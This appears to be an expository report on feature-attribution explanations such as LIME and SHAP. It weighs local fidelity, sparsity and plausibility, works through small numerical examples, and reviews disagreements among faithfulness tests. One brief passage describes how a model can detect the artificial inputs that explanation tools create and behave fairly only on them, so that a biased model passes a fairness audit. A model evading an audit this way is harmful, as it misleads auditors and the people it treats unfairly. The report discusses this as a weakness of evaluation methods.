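# Local fidelity, sparsity and human plausibility as goals for feature-attribution explanations

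## What a feature attribution is and what is asked of it

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution to that output. The parts, or features, may be the words of an e-mail, patches of a photograph or the columns of a table of loan applicants. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, a negative score means that it pushed the output down, and a score near zero means that it made little difference.

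Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as e-mails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. For a new input, it computes a score for each class, usually a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can read a very simple classifier directly if it is a short list of words and weights, but nobody can read a neural network with millions of parameters that way. A feature attribution is a substitute for reading the model directly, and it covers one input at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare that short list with existing medical knowledge.

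*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that scores of this kind were the most common form of explanation. The scores are local, so a word that matters a great deal across a collection of documents can have a score near zero in one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these are causal effects in the world only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

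Some explanations name a subset of the features as the reason for the output, without giving scores. Researchers call this subset a rationale. They make many rationales by keeping only the few highest-scoring features of an attribution.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016 and tested it on people. It remains one of the most widely used methods. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, because it works only from the inputs it feeds in and the scores the model returns.

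LIME first represents the input as a list of binary features. For text, each distinct word has a feature, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a photograph, each feature corresponds to a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and setting it to 0 greys out the patch. The explanation refers only to these features, although the model itself may use something different that a reader can't interpret, such as lists of numbers that represent words.

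Next, LIME makes altered copies of the input by turning switches off at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure for text. For each copy, LIME picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. If it picks "good" and the word occurs ten times in the document, all ten occurrences are deleted. LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, and the model scores each one.

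Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives a small example of a feature attribution. A decision tree too deep to read gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. Molnar lists copies of the comment with some words removed. The probability stays at 0.99 in every listed copy that contains "channel!" and drops to 0.17 in the others, whichever other words are removed. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives "visit" and the winking face a weight of zero.

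Copies close to the original count for more than distant ones. For text, closeness depends only on how many of the distinct words are missing. With the default setting that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, a copy of a five-word document missing one word gets a weight of about 0.91, and a copy missing four gets about 0.09. The altered copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood, the region where the explanation has to hold.

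Finally LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the original model inside the neighbourhood. The usual choice is a linear one, which adds up a weight for each switch that is on. Those weights are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as a single objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input to explain and ξ(x) is its explanation. The original model is f, and f(x) is the score for the class in question. G is the family of surrogates under consideration, such as all linear models over the switches, and g is one member of it. πₓ is the closeness weighting around x. L is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω(g) is a measure of how complicated g is. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

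L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is an altered copy in the form the model takes as input, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of switches. The closeness πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to set a hard limit on the number of features, though it could instead add a small penalty for each extra one. Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more. The user picks K, and LIME searches for the surrogate within that limit that best imitates the model.

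Finding the best set of K features exactly is impractical, because even a 50-word document contains almost 16 million sets of six words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called K-LASSO. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. When the penalty is heavy enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty decreases, features gain nonzero weights, typically one at a time, and K-LASSO stops when K features have them. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk towards zero, and fits new weights for the chosen features by least squares. This method is approximate, so another set of K features may sometimes approximate the model better.

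The procedure has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody has a principled way to choose the width σ. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document against the width and found that it was negative at a narrow width and positive at a wider one. Molnar considers the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME on tabular data. The second weakness is that the surrogate is linear. If the model is sharply nonlinear even close to x, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it well, though checking the remaining loss will reveal the poor fit.

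### SHAP

The other common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They also compared its scores with human intuition. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the model's score when i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time, starting from none. The values add up exactly to the difference between the model's score for the input and a base score with no features known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of the additive form that LIME also uses, only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number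 of model evaluations needed to compute the values exactly doubles with each added feature, so a variant called KernelSHAP estimates them with a regression like LIME's, replacing the closeness weights with weights derived from the Shapley formula. The meaning of "not known" remains open, and the scores depend on it. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets a half if the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets everything if the reference is (1, 0), and both results are correct.

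### The three goals

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation. This report covers three that people want from feature attributions: local fidelity (which Nauta and colleagues call correctness), sparsity (compactness) and plausibility (coherence).

Local fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs near the one explained. Many papers call it faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness more ambitiously, as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process, but the common measures compare inputs and scores. They also argue that fidelity comes in degrees, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a strict yes-or-no test would nearly always find it unfaithful.

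LIME's loss is one measure of local fidelity. A closely related measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attribution predicts for an altered input and the actual change. For rationales, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, uses two tests. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the named features are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the named features are removed, so a large fall is good.

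These tests can disagree. Suppose a spam filter reacts to either of two words, "free" and "prize", a message contains both, and the rationale lists only "free". Keeping only "free" leaves the score high, so the rationale gets a perfect result for sufficiency. Deleting "free" also leaves the score high, because "prize" is still there, so comprehensiveness is zero. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to the explanations themselves, since a list of words does not specify whether the prediction depended on those words or whether those words would have been enough. A person has to decide which of the two the list is meant to convey before testing it makes sense.

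Sparsity is how few features an explanation names, and K is the largest number allowed. It is by far the easiest of the three goals to measure. It matters because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, users cannot be expected to understand why a model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contributed to it, even when every weight is shown. In US consumer credit, explanations must in practice be both brief and faithful. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then reports the k factors with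 the largest shares.

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people regard as good reasons for the output. It is usually measured by agreement with a human rationale, the set of words that annotators mark as the reason for the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues score the overlap with several measures, including precision (the share of the explanation's words that the annotators also marked), recall (the share of the annotators' words that the explanation includes) and F1, which combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Annotators do not fully agree with one another. The average F1 between an individual annotator and the majority was 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Annotators also mark what a person would go by, without seeing the model, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that agreement with them does not establish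 that the model relied on the same words.

Current work distinguishes plausibility from fidelity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats them as properties that need not improve together, and adds another, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a concrete goal. The audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scores agreement with human highlights separately from its three measures of fidelity. It covers six decision models and uses 100 inputs, of which 60 are sentence pairs with human highlights and 40 are medical triage cases with planted clinical signs. KernelSHAP beat the simpler method of deleting one word at a time on all three fidelity measures.

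### A document of five words

A small invented example illustrates the three goals, using words from a real case. In the real case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

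In the invented version a document contains five words, and the model's score for the class "Christianity" is

score = 0.10 + 0.35 Posting + 0.20 Host + 0.10 Re + 0.05 faith + 0.10 Bible

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. With all five present the score is 0.90. Five switches have 32 possible settings, and for simplicity all 32 count equally as the neighbourhood. The surrogate may also choose its own constant term, or intercept.

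An explanation that lists all five words with these weights reproduces the model exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME behaves sensibly on linear models in general, because the weight it gives a word is approximately the model's coefficient for that word times the word's value in the document.

A shorter explanation has to leave some variation in the score unexplained. Across the 32 settings each word is present in exactly half, and the presence of one word says nothing about the presence of another. A switch that is on half the time has a variance of 1/4, so a word with weight w contributes w²/4 to the variance of the score, and the contributions simply add up. Leaving a word out loses its contribution and nothing else, because the intercept rises by w/2 to absorb the word's average effect. The factor of 1/4 is common to all five words and cancels. Each word's share of the variation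 is therefore its squared weight over the sum of squares:

| Word | Weight | Squared weight | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 66.2% |
| Host | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 21.6% |
| Re | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 5.4% |
| faith | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.4% |
| Bible | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 5.4% |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.1850 | 100% |

The best two-word explanation consists of the words with the largest squared weights, Posting and Host, which together capture 88% of the variation (0.1625/0.1850). K-LASSO with K = 2 would choose the same pair, since in this neighbourhood the words enter the formula in order of weight. The pair that a person would pick, faith and Bible, captures 7% (0.0125/0.1850). Squaring widens the gap between the pairs, which hold 69% and 19% of the total weight.

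Suppose now that an annotator marks faith and Bible as the reason for calling the document Christian. All three explanations then have a score on each goal:

| Explanation | Words named | Variation captured | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | F1 with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words | 5 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Posting, Host | 2 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
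| faith, Bible | 2 | 7% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

No row is best on every measure. The five-word explanation has the highest fidelity but is the longest. Its plausibility score of 0.57 is rather generous, because F1 counts which words are listed but ignores their scores, and most of the weight is on Posting and Host. The explanation with only Posting and Host is three words shorter but loses 12% of the variation, and an annotator would reject both words. When the model sees only those two words, its score is 0.65, still above one half. The score is 0.25 when it sees only faith and Bible, so it no longer puts the document in the class that those words are supposed to explain.

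The three explanations have the same ranking in the sufficiency and comprehensiveness columns. This is always true in a purely additive model, because the contributions of the named words and the remaining words add up to the same total, here 0.80. The two measures can disagree, as with "free" and "prize", only when words interact.

The percentages, unlike the ranking of words by weight, depend on the neighbourhood. LIME draws copies in a way that makes the five words tend to appear and vanish together. If the 32 settings come up as often as LIME would draw them, with no closeness weighting, Posting and Host capture 90% and faith and Bible capture 26%. Faith and Bible do better, even though the model is unchanged, because their presence now helps predict the presence of Posting and Host, so fitting the surrogate gives them larger weights.

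### The main positions

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should evaluate fidelity by itself and keep human judgement out of the test, because human judgement measures plausibility. Ribeiro and colleagues also insist on fidelity, but only within a length that the reader can handle, and Molnar adds that the user always has to set the compromise between fidelity and length. In favour of plausibility, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may gain more from explanations that fit their situation and their established ways of reasoning than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Shanklin and colleagues hold that even the choice among tests of fidelity is not neutral and depends on what the explanation is for.

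## The case for matching the model first

If an explanation is a report of what a model did, its accuracy matters more than its brevity or plausibility. A short report that is wrong saves readers time but misinforms them. A wrong report that sounds sensible is worse, because readers have no reason to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because a judge given no explanation would at least be aware that they did not know the model's reasons.

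It is easy to produce convincing explanations that have no connection to the model. Some systems attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write the kind of reasons people give, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to how the classifier reached its output.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if readers understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They can judge only whether it is plausible. For the same reason, human annotators cannot supply correct explanations to test against. Annotators who mark the words that make a film review positive do not know which words led a particular neural network to call it positive.

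The case against human labels is clearest when the model gives a wrong answer. Something in the input still drove its score, and a developer who wants to fix the error needs to know what it was. An accurate explanation of the error would do badly on any test that uses human labels, because the annotators marked the evidence for the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want fidelity tests that work the same way for correct and incorrect outputs. They also want these tests applied to models that their designers call interpretable. Many researchers treated a neural network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

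The same reasoning applies to stability. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) argue in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that if a model's output jumps between two nearly identical inputs, an accurate explanation should jump too. Such jumps make the scores look unreliable, and some methods smooth them out. The smoothed scores would then describe the behaviour the user expects instead of the model's actual behaviour.

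Putting fidelity first doesn't require a perfect match. Since fidelity comes in degrees, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a way to decide when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest grading fidelity by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, as local fidelity does, so that a user could trust the explanation of one output even if the method fails elsewhere.

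### LIME's evidence from 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that are small and simple by current standards. The results are dated, but they show what an accurate explanation is useful for.

The most direct test of local fidelity requires a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review. They counted how many of those features appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which keeps deleting the word that contributes most until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, because deleting one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

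This evidence is good but narrow. It shows that LIME listed the right words, but not whether it gave them the right weights. Nobody can repeat the test directly on an ordinary neural network, because there is no known list of features to check against. The result therefore carries over only if LIME behaves similarly on models that are much harder to approximate.

The newsgroup experiment showed the practical value of finding what a model actually relies on. Besides the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host", Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second one after manually removing many words that would not help outside the newsgroups. They then collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to test both classifiers in practice.

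| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The test messages came from the same newsgroups as the training messages and contained the same headers and prolific posters' names, so using these features raised the original classifier's test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers side by side. The workers knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and each saw six documents with up to six words per explanation. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the websites, and did best with LIME explanations of documents chosen by a selection procedure to cover many different important words.

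In a further experiment, ten workers read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately on each worker's choices. Five new workers then marked words for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a final round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Average accuracy on the websites rose, although no worker knew that the websites existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

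These workers used their sense of what counts as a good reason to judge the model. "Posting" is a bad reason for calling a message atheist, and because the explanation listed it, the workers could reject the classifier. If both sets of explanations had listed only sensible words such as "God" and "Bible", the workers would have had no basis for choosing. The best argument for putting fidelity ahead of plausibility is that people can usefully judge a model's reasons only when the explanation gives those reasons accurately. The experiment is weaker as evidence that LIME itself is accurate, because workers also did well with explanations from the simpler deletion method, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn in general against inferring fidelity from how well users perform.

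In their best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the snow, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the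 snow.

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have become more suspicious on a second look anyway. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 out of 27 is hard to attribute to a second look alone. An explanation that highlighted the animal's face, as most people would expect, would have given the students no reason to lose trust.

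### When two tests of fidelity disagree

The main objection to putting fidelity first is that "matching the model" can mean several things. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers were using their own tests, often unique to one paper. They also found that tests which erase words assume that features contribute independently, though they did not endorse that assumption. The three tests introduced earlier show what happens when the assumption fails.

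Let f(x) be the model's score for the output under explanation. Let φ be an attribution, written as a list of scores, and R a rationale, a set of named features. Write x_R for the input with only the features in R kept, and x∖R for the input with those features removed. Then

infidelity(φ) = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x_R)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x∖R)

In the first formula, I is an alteration to the input. When each feature is either on or off, I has a 1 for each feature that the tester removes and a 0 for the rest. The product φ·I adds up the scores of the removed features, which gives the fall in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. E is the average over the alterations the tester has chosen, and lower infidelity is better.

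Now take a model with four features and the score

f = 0.5 (a OR b) + 0.5 (c AND d)

The model adds 0.5 if at least one of a and b is present, and another 0.5 if c and d are both present. All four are present in the input, so the score is 1. Suppose the explanation may name only one feature, either a or c.

| Rationale | Score if only it is kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score if it is removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
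|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

{a} is the better explanation by sufficiency, but {c} is better by comprehensiveness. Feature a produces half the score alone, but removing it has no effect when b is there to replace it. Feature c contributes nothing alone, yet removing it from the full set halves the score. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The score that Shanklin and colleagues used in their proof of such reversals has the same property.

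Allowing a longer explanation does not resolve the disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With three features allowed, keeping only {a, c, d} preserves the whole score, so that set has perfect sufficiency, but removing it leaves b, which still scores 0.5. The set {a, b, c} has perfect comprehensiveness because d alone scores zero, but keeping only {a, b, c} loses half the score. Only the full set of four features is perfect on both measures.

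Infidelity can agree with either test, depending on which alterations are averaged. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0 for a or b and by 0.5 for c or d. Removing three at a time lowers it by 0.5 if the remaining feature is a or b, and by 1 if it is c or d. The table gives the infidelity of three attributions under both schemes.

| Attribution (a, b, c, d) | One feature removed at a time | Three features removed at a time |
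|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The perfect attribution under one scheme gives all the credit to two features that get none under the other. The last row contains the Shapley values, measured from a reference with no features present. These are the same for all four features, although a and b work differently from c and d.

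### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that this dependence on the chosen alterations is general. They examined eight popular attribution methods, among them LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as a feature changes slightly. All eight, they proved, solve the same kind of problem:

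g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

The notation follows LIME's objective, with x₀ for the input, ξ for a random alteration drawn from the neighbourhood and ℓ for the loss on the altered input. In all eight methods, G is the family of linear models, and only the neighbourhood and the loss differ. For example, LIME switches features off, while SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to numerical features and averages the gradients. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same output even when each is accurate in its own neighbourhood.

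Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in learning theory. Define the distance between the model and the family of surrogates as

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs

Even if an explanation has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood, however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst loss is at least d(f, G). By definition, every surrogate in the family has a loss of at least d(f, G) on some input, so its worst loss is at least that large in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

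For the four-feature model, no additive formula has a smaller worst-case error than the one that gives 0.25 to each feature, which is off by 0.25 in eight of the 16 possible settings. Any attribution that is exact in one neighbourhood of this model must therefore be off by at least 0.25 somewhere else.

The theorem weakens the case for fidelity less than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that anyone cares about the inputs in it. Once the user has fixed a neighbourhood and a loss, there is a best explanation, which Han and colleagues identify exactly. If the model is simple enough to belong to G, then d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. They propose using this case to check methods, since a method should be able to reproduce a model that is itself simple. When they explained a linear regression of life expectancy in different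 countries, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP returned each weight multiplied by the value of its feature.

As a result, anyone who compares methods by altering features can largely decide the winner by choosing the alteration. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on the same life-expectancy data, altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. If a method ranks features well, the output should change little. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods with features set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best with random noise added.

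Users may also be wrong about which neighbourhood they are getting. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) found in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that the common methods are not very local on tables of numbers. SHAP and the version of LIME for tables fill in missing features with values from the whole population, including people or objects quite unlike the one in question. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model with two features whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when x₁ is above zero and −4 otherwise. A small change in x₁ therefore affects the output only near zero, but both methods gave x₁ the same attribution whether it lay just above zero or far above it.

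The choice of comparison data can even reverse an attribution's sign. If an input's output is lower than that of every similar input but higher than the population average, SHAP gives a positive attribution. A variant that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose, which compares the input with nearby data, gives a negative one. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader who does not know which one was made could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Making the neighbourhood as small as possible is not a general solution either. In the two-feature model, a straight-line fit to nearby inputs gave x₂ a positive attribution when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, even though x₂ lowers the output there.

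An explanation can fit the model well inside the neighbourhood and still name the wrong features. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give low scores to everyone in an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes in the data. A surrogate that uses only income may match this model closely, and the explanation would then make a biased model look unbiased. Testing on realistic inputs makes the error harder to detect, because income and ethnicity are correlated in real data and the surrogate's predictions rarely differ from the model's.

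Potyka and colleagues respond with separate requirements for the sign and the size of a score. If a feature's score is positive, raising that feature slightly must raise the output, and the size of the score must reflect by how much. For smooth models with numerical inputs, they prove that any method that gets the signs right must agree in sign with the gradient. But even a correct sign holds only for changes up to some size. In one of their examples, no single sign is correct across the feature's whole range because the model gives a high probability to values far from zero. Raising the feature from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.50, but raising it further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73.

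### Inputs unlike any in training

To separate the effect of income from that of ethnicity, a tester has to change one without the other, which tends to produce inputs that never occur in reality. Deleting words has the same result. If a model was trained only on complete film reviews, its score for a review with half the words deleted may have little to do with what it learned about reviews.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, removing the features certainly caused the measured fall in the score. But the fall may not reflect what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect an attribution to show. On inputs unlike any in the data, the score depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

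One example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its score for "wonderful", a standard method replaces the word with a placeholder for a hidden word and measures how much the score changes. The classifier never saw the placeholder in training, so its score for the placeholder is more or less arbitrary. Each word's attribution is the difference between that word's score and this arbitrary one.

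Unfamiliar inputs also make deception possible. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that someone can train a detector to tell real data from the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. A model built with this detector can treat real people unfairly but behave fairly on the artificial inputs, which makes its Shapley values look fair.

One early remedy removes the supposedly important features from the training data as well, retrains the model and checks whether performance drops. The altered inputs then resemble the data the model was trained on. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that this takes a lot of computation, that the pattern of missing features can leak the correct label, and that the test uses a different model from the one being explained.

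Hase and colleagues proposed training the model on texts with words removed. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. They then compared explanation methods, allowing each the same amount of computation. Their own search procedure consistently beat trying out random subsets of words, but no other method did, including LIME. The comparison favours such procedures because they look directly for the subset with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, but it also shows how far a popular method can fall short of the best score achievable on a given test.

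Madsen and colleagues developed the idea for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. During the final stage of training, they leave half the examples in each batch whole and hide a random share of the words in the rest, anywhere from none to all. They found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. To test an explanation, they hide the words it ranks highest, recompute the ranking for the remaining words, hide the next group, and so on until none remain. They count the explanation as faithful only if performance falls further than it would if they hid random words. Recomputing matters because a word like "prize" may become important only after a word like "free" is hidden. At each step they also test statistically whether the model's internal activity still resembles its activity in training. Explanation methods that work by hiding words were consistently more accurate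 on models trained this way.

In August 2026 a team at the company Guide Labs extended this to the main training of a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful attribution by two conditions. The first is agreement. The attribution predicts how much the output will change under an intervention, such as hiding a word, and the prediction must be close to the change that happens:

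|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the model's score for an output word, Δ̂ is the change computed from the attribution alone, and ξ is a tolerance. The second condition, validity, is that the model met interventions of that kind in training. By these standards, a gradient can fail on agreement, because it describes tiny changes and people usually want to know about removing a whole word. Deleting words from the input of an ordinary model fails on validity.

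Their own model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and was trained to restore randomly hidden words in text, so its training included many inputs with missing words. On average, its benchmark results were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with two to 16 times as much computation. Making explanations valid in this way therefore seems to reduce performance only modestly, at least at this size. But it requires training, so people who want to explain an existing model must either retrain it and explain the result, or accept alterations unlike anything in the model's training.

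Whether Steerling-8B's word scores predict the effect of actually hiding a word should still be measured each time. The scores come from a method that averages gradients along a straight line from the placeholder to the actual word. Hiding words during training shows the model only the two ends of this line, never a blend of word and placeholder, although Madsen and colleagues describe the points on the line as states that the model was trained on.

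Training the model on inputs with features removed also does not resolve the disagreement between tests. If the four-feature model had trained on all 16 of its settings, each score would be meaningful, but {a} would still score best on sufficiency and {c} on comprehensiveness.

### Choosing the test by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to choose between the tests. They describe any test of fidelity by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some, like infidelity, check whether attribution scores predict changes in output. Others, like comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the named features changes the output. The rest check whether the named features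 can support the output or whether disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged.

Each of the eight tests defines a different quantity and computes it correctly, so better measurement would not make them agree. The researchers behind them share an idea of what accuracy is, since all eight tests compare an explanation with the model's scores on altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "be accurate about the model" is an incomplete instruction, because a list of features alone contains no definite claim to check. They find a precedent in a later paper, from 2021, in which Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete and proposed to complete it with the causal story that people read into an explanation.

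The explanation's purpose has to fill this gap. Shanklin and colleagues would look at the explanation's form, the rules it has to satisfy and how people will use it. In the four-feature example, someone who wants to know which single change would lower the score needs comprehensiveness, and the answer is c or d. The same test could badly mislead someone checking for discrimination. Suppose that a is a person's ethnicity and b is a postcode that reveals it. Removing only a doesn't change the score, so the model would pass the comprehensiveness test even though half its score comes from ethnicity. Keeping only a would show that the model relies on ethnicity.

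An explanation's purpose does not always determine how to calculate its attributions. Shanklin and colleagues examined the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. The purpose of these notices favoured comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, but it did not determine how to divide an effect that two factors produce only together.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule still holds after this reply, but in a narrower form. Once people have decided what an explanation should convey, its accuracy depends on the model, not on an annotator's opinion of the reasons. The decision has to come first, because a company that runs several tests before deciding can publish the one that makes its explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting which test was chosen and why, so that outsiders can dispute the choice.

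## The case for short explanations

An accurate explanation is no use to someone who cannot understand it. If fidelity were the only goal, the best explanation of a model would be the model itself. A bank could send a rejected applicant every parameter of its neural network, and the applicant could in principle recompute the score, but would still not know why the bank had refused the loan. An explanation has to change what someone understands. On this view, that requires some loss of fidelity, and the question is how small the loss can be in an explanation short enough for people to follow.

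Another reason to keep explanations short is that someone who receives 300 scores will look at a few and ignore the rest. The reader shortens the explanation anyway, but without knowing how much fidelity is lost. A method that limits itself to K features can at least look for the K that preserve the most fidelity, as LIME does. A company that would rather not draw attention to one of its reasons can also disclose it far down a long list and expect nobody to read that far.

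### The psychological evidence

Advocates of short explanations often point to limits on human memory and reasoning. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who develop methods for finding short explanations, cite limits of about seven items in short-term memory and four or five interacting variables.

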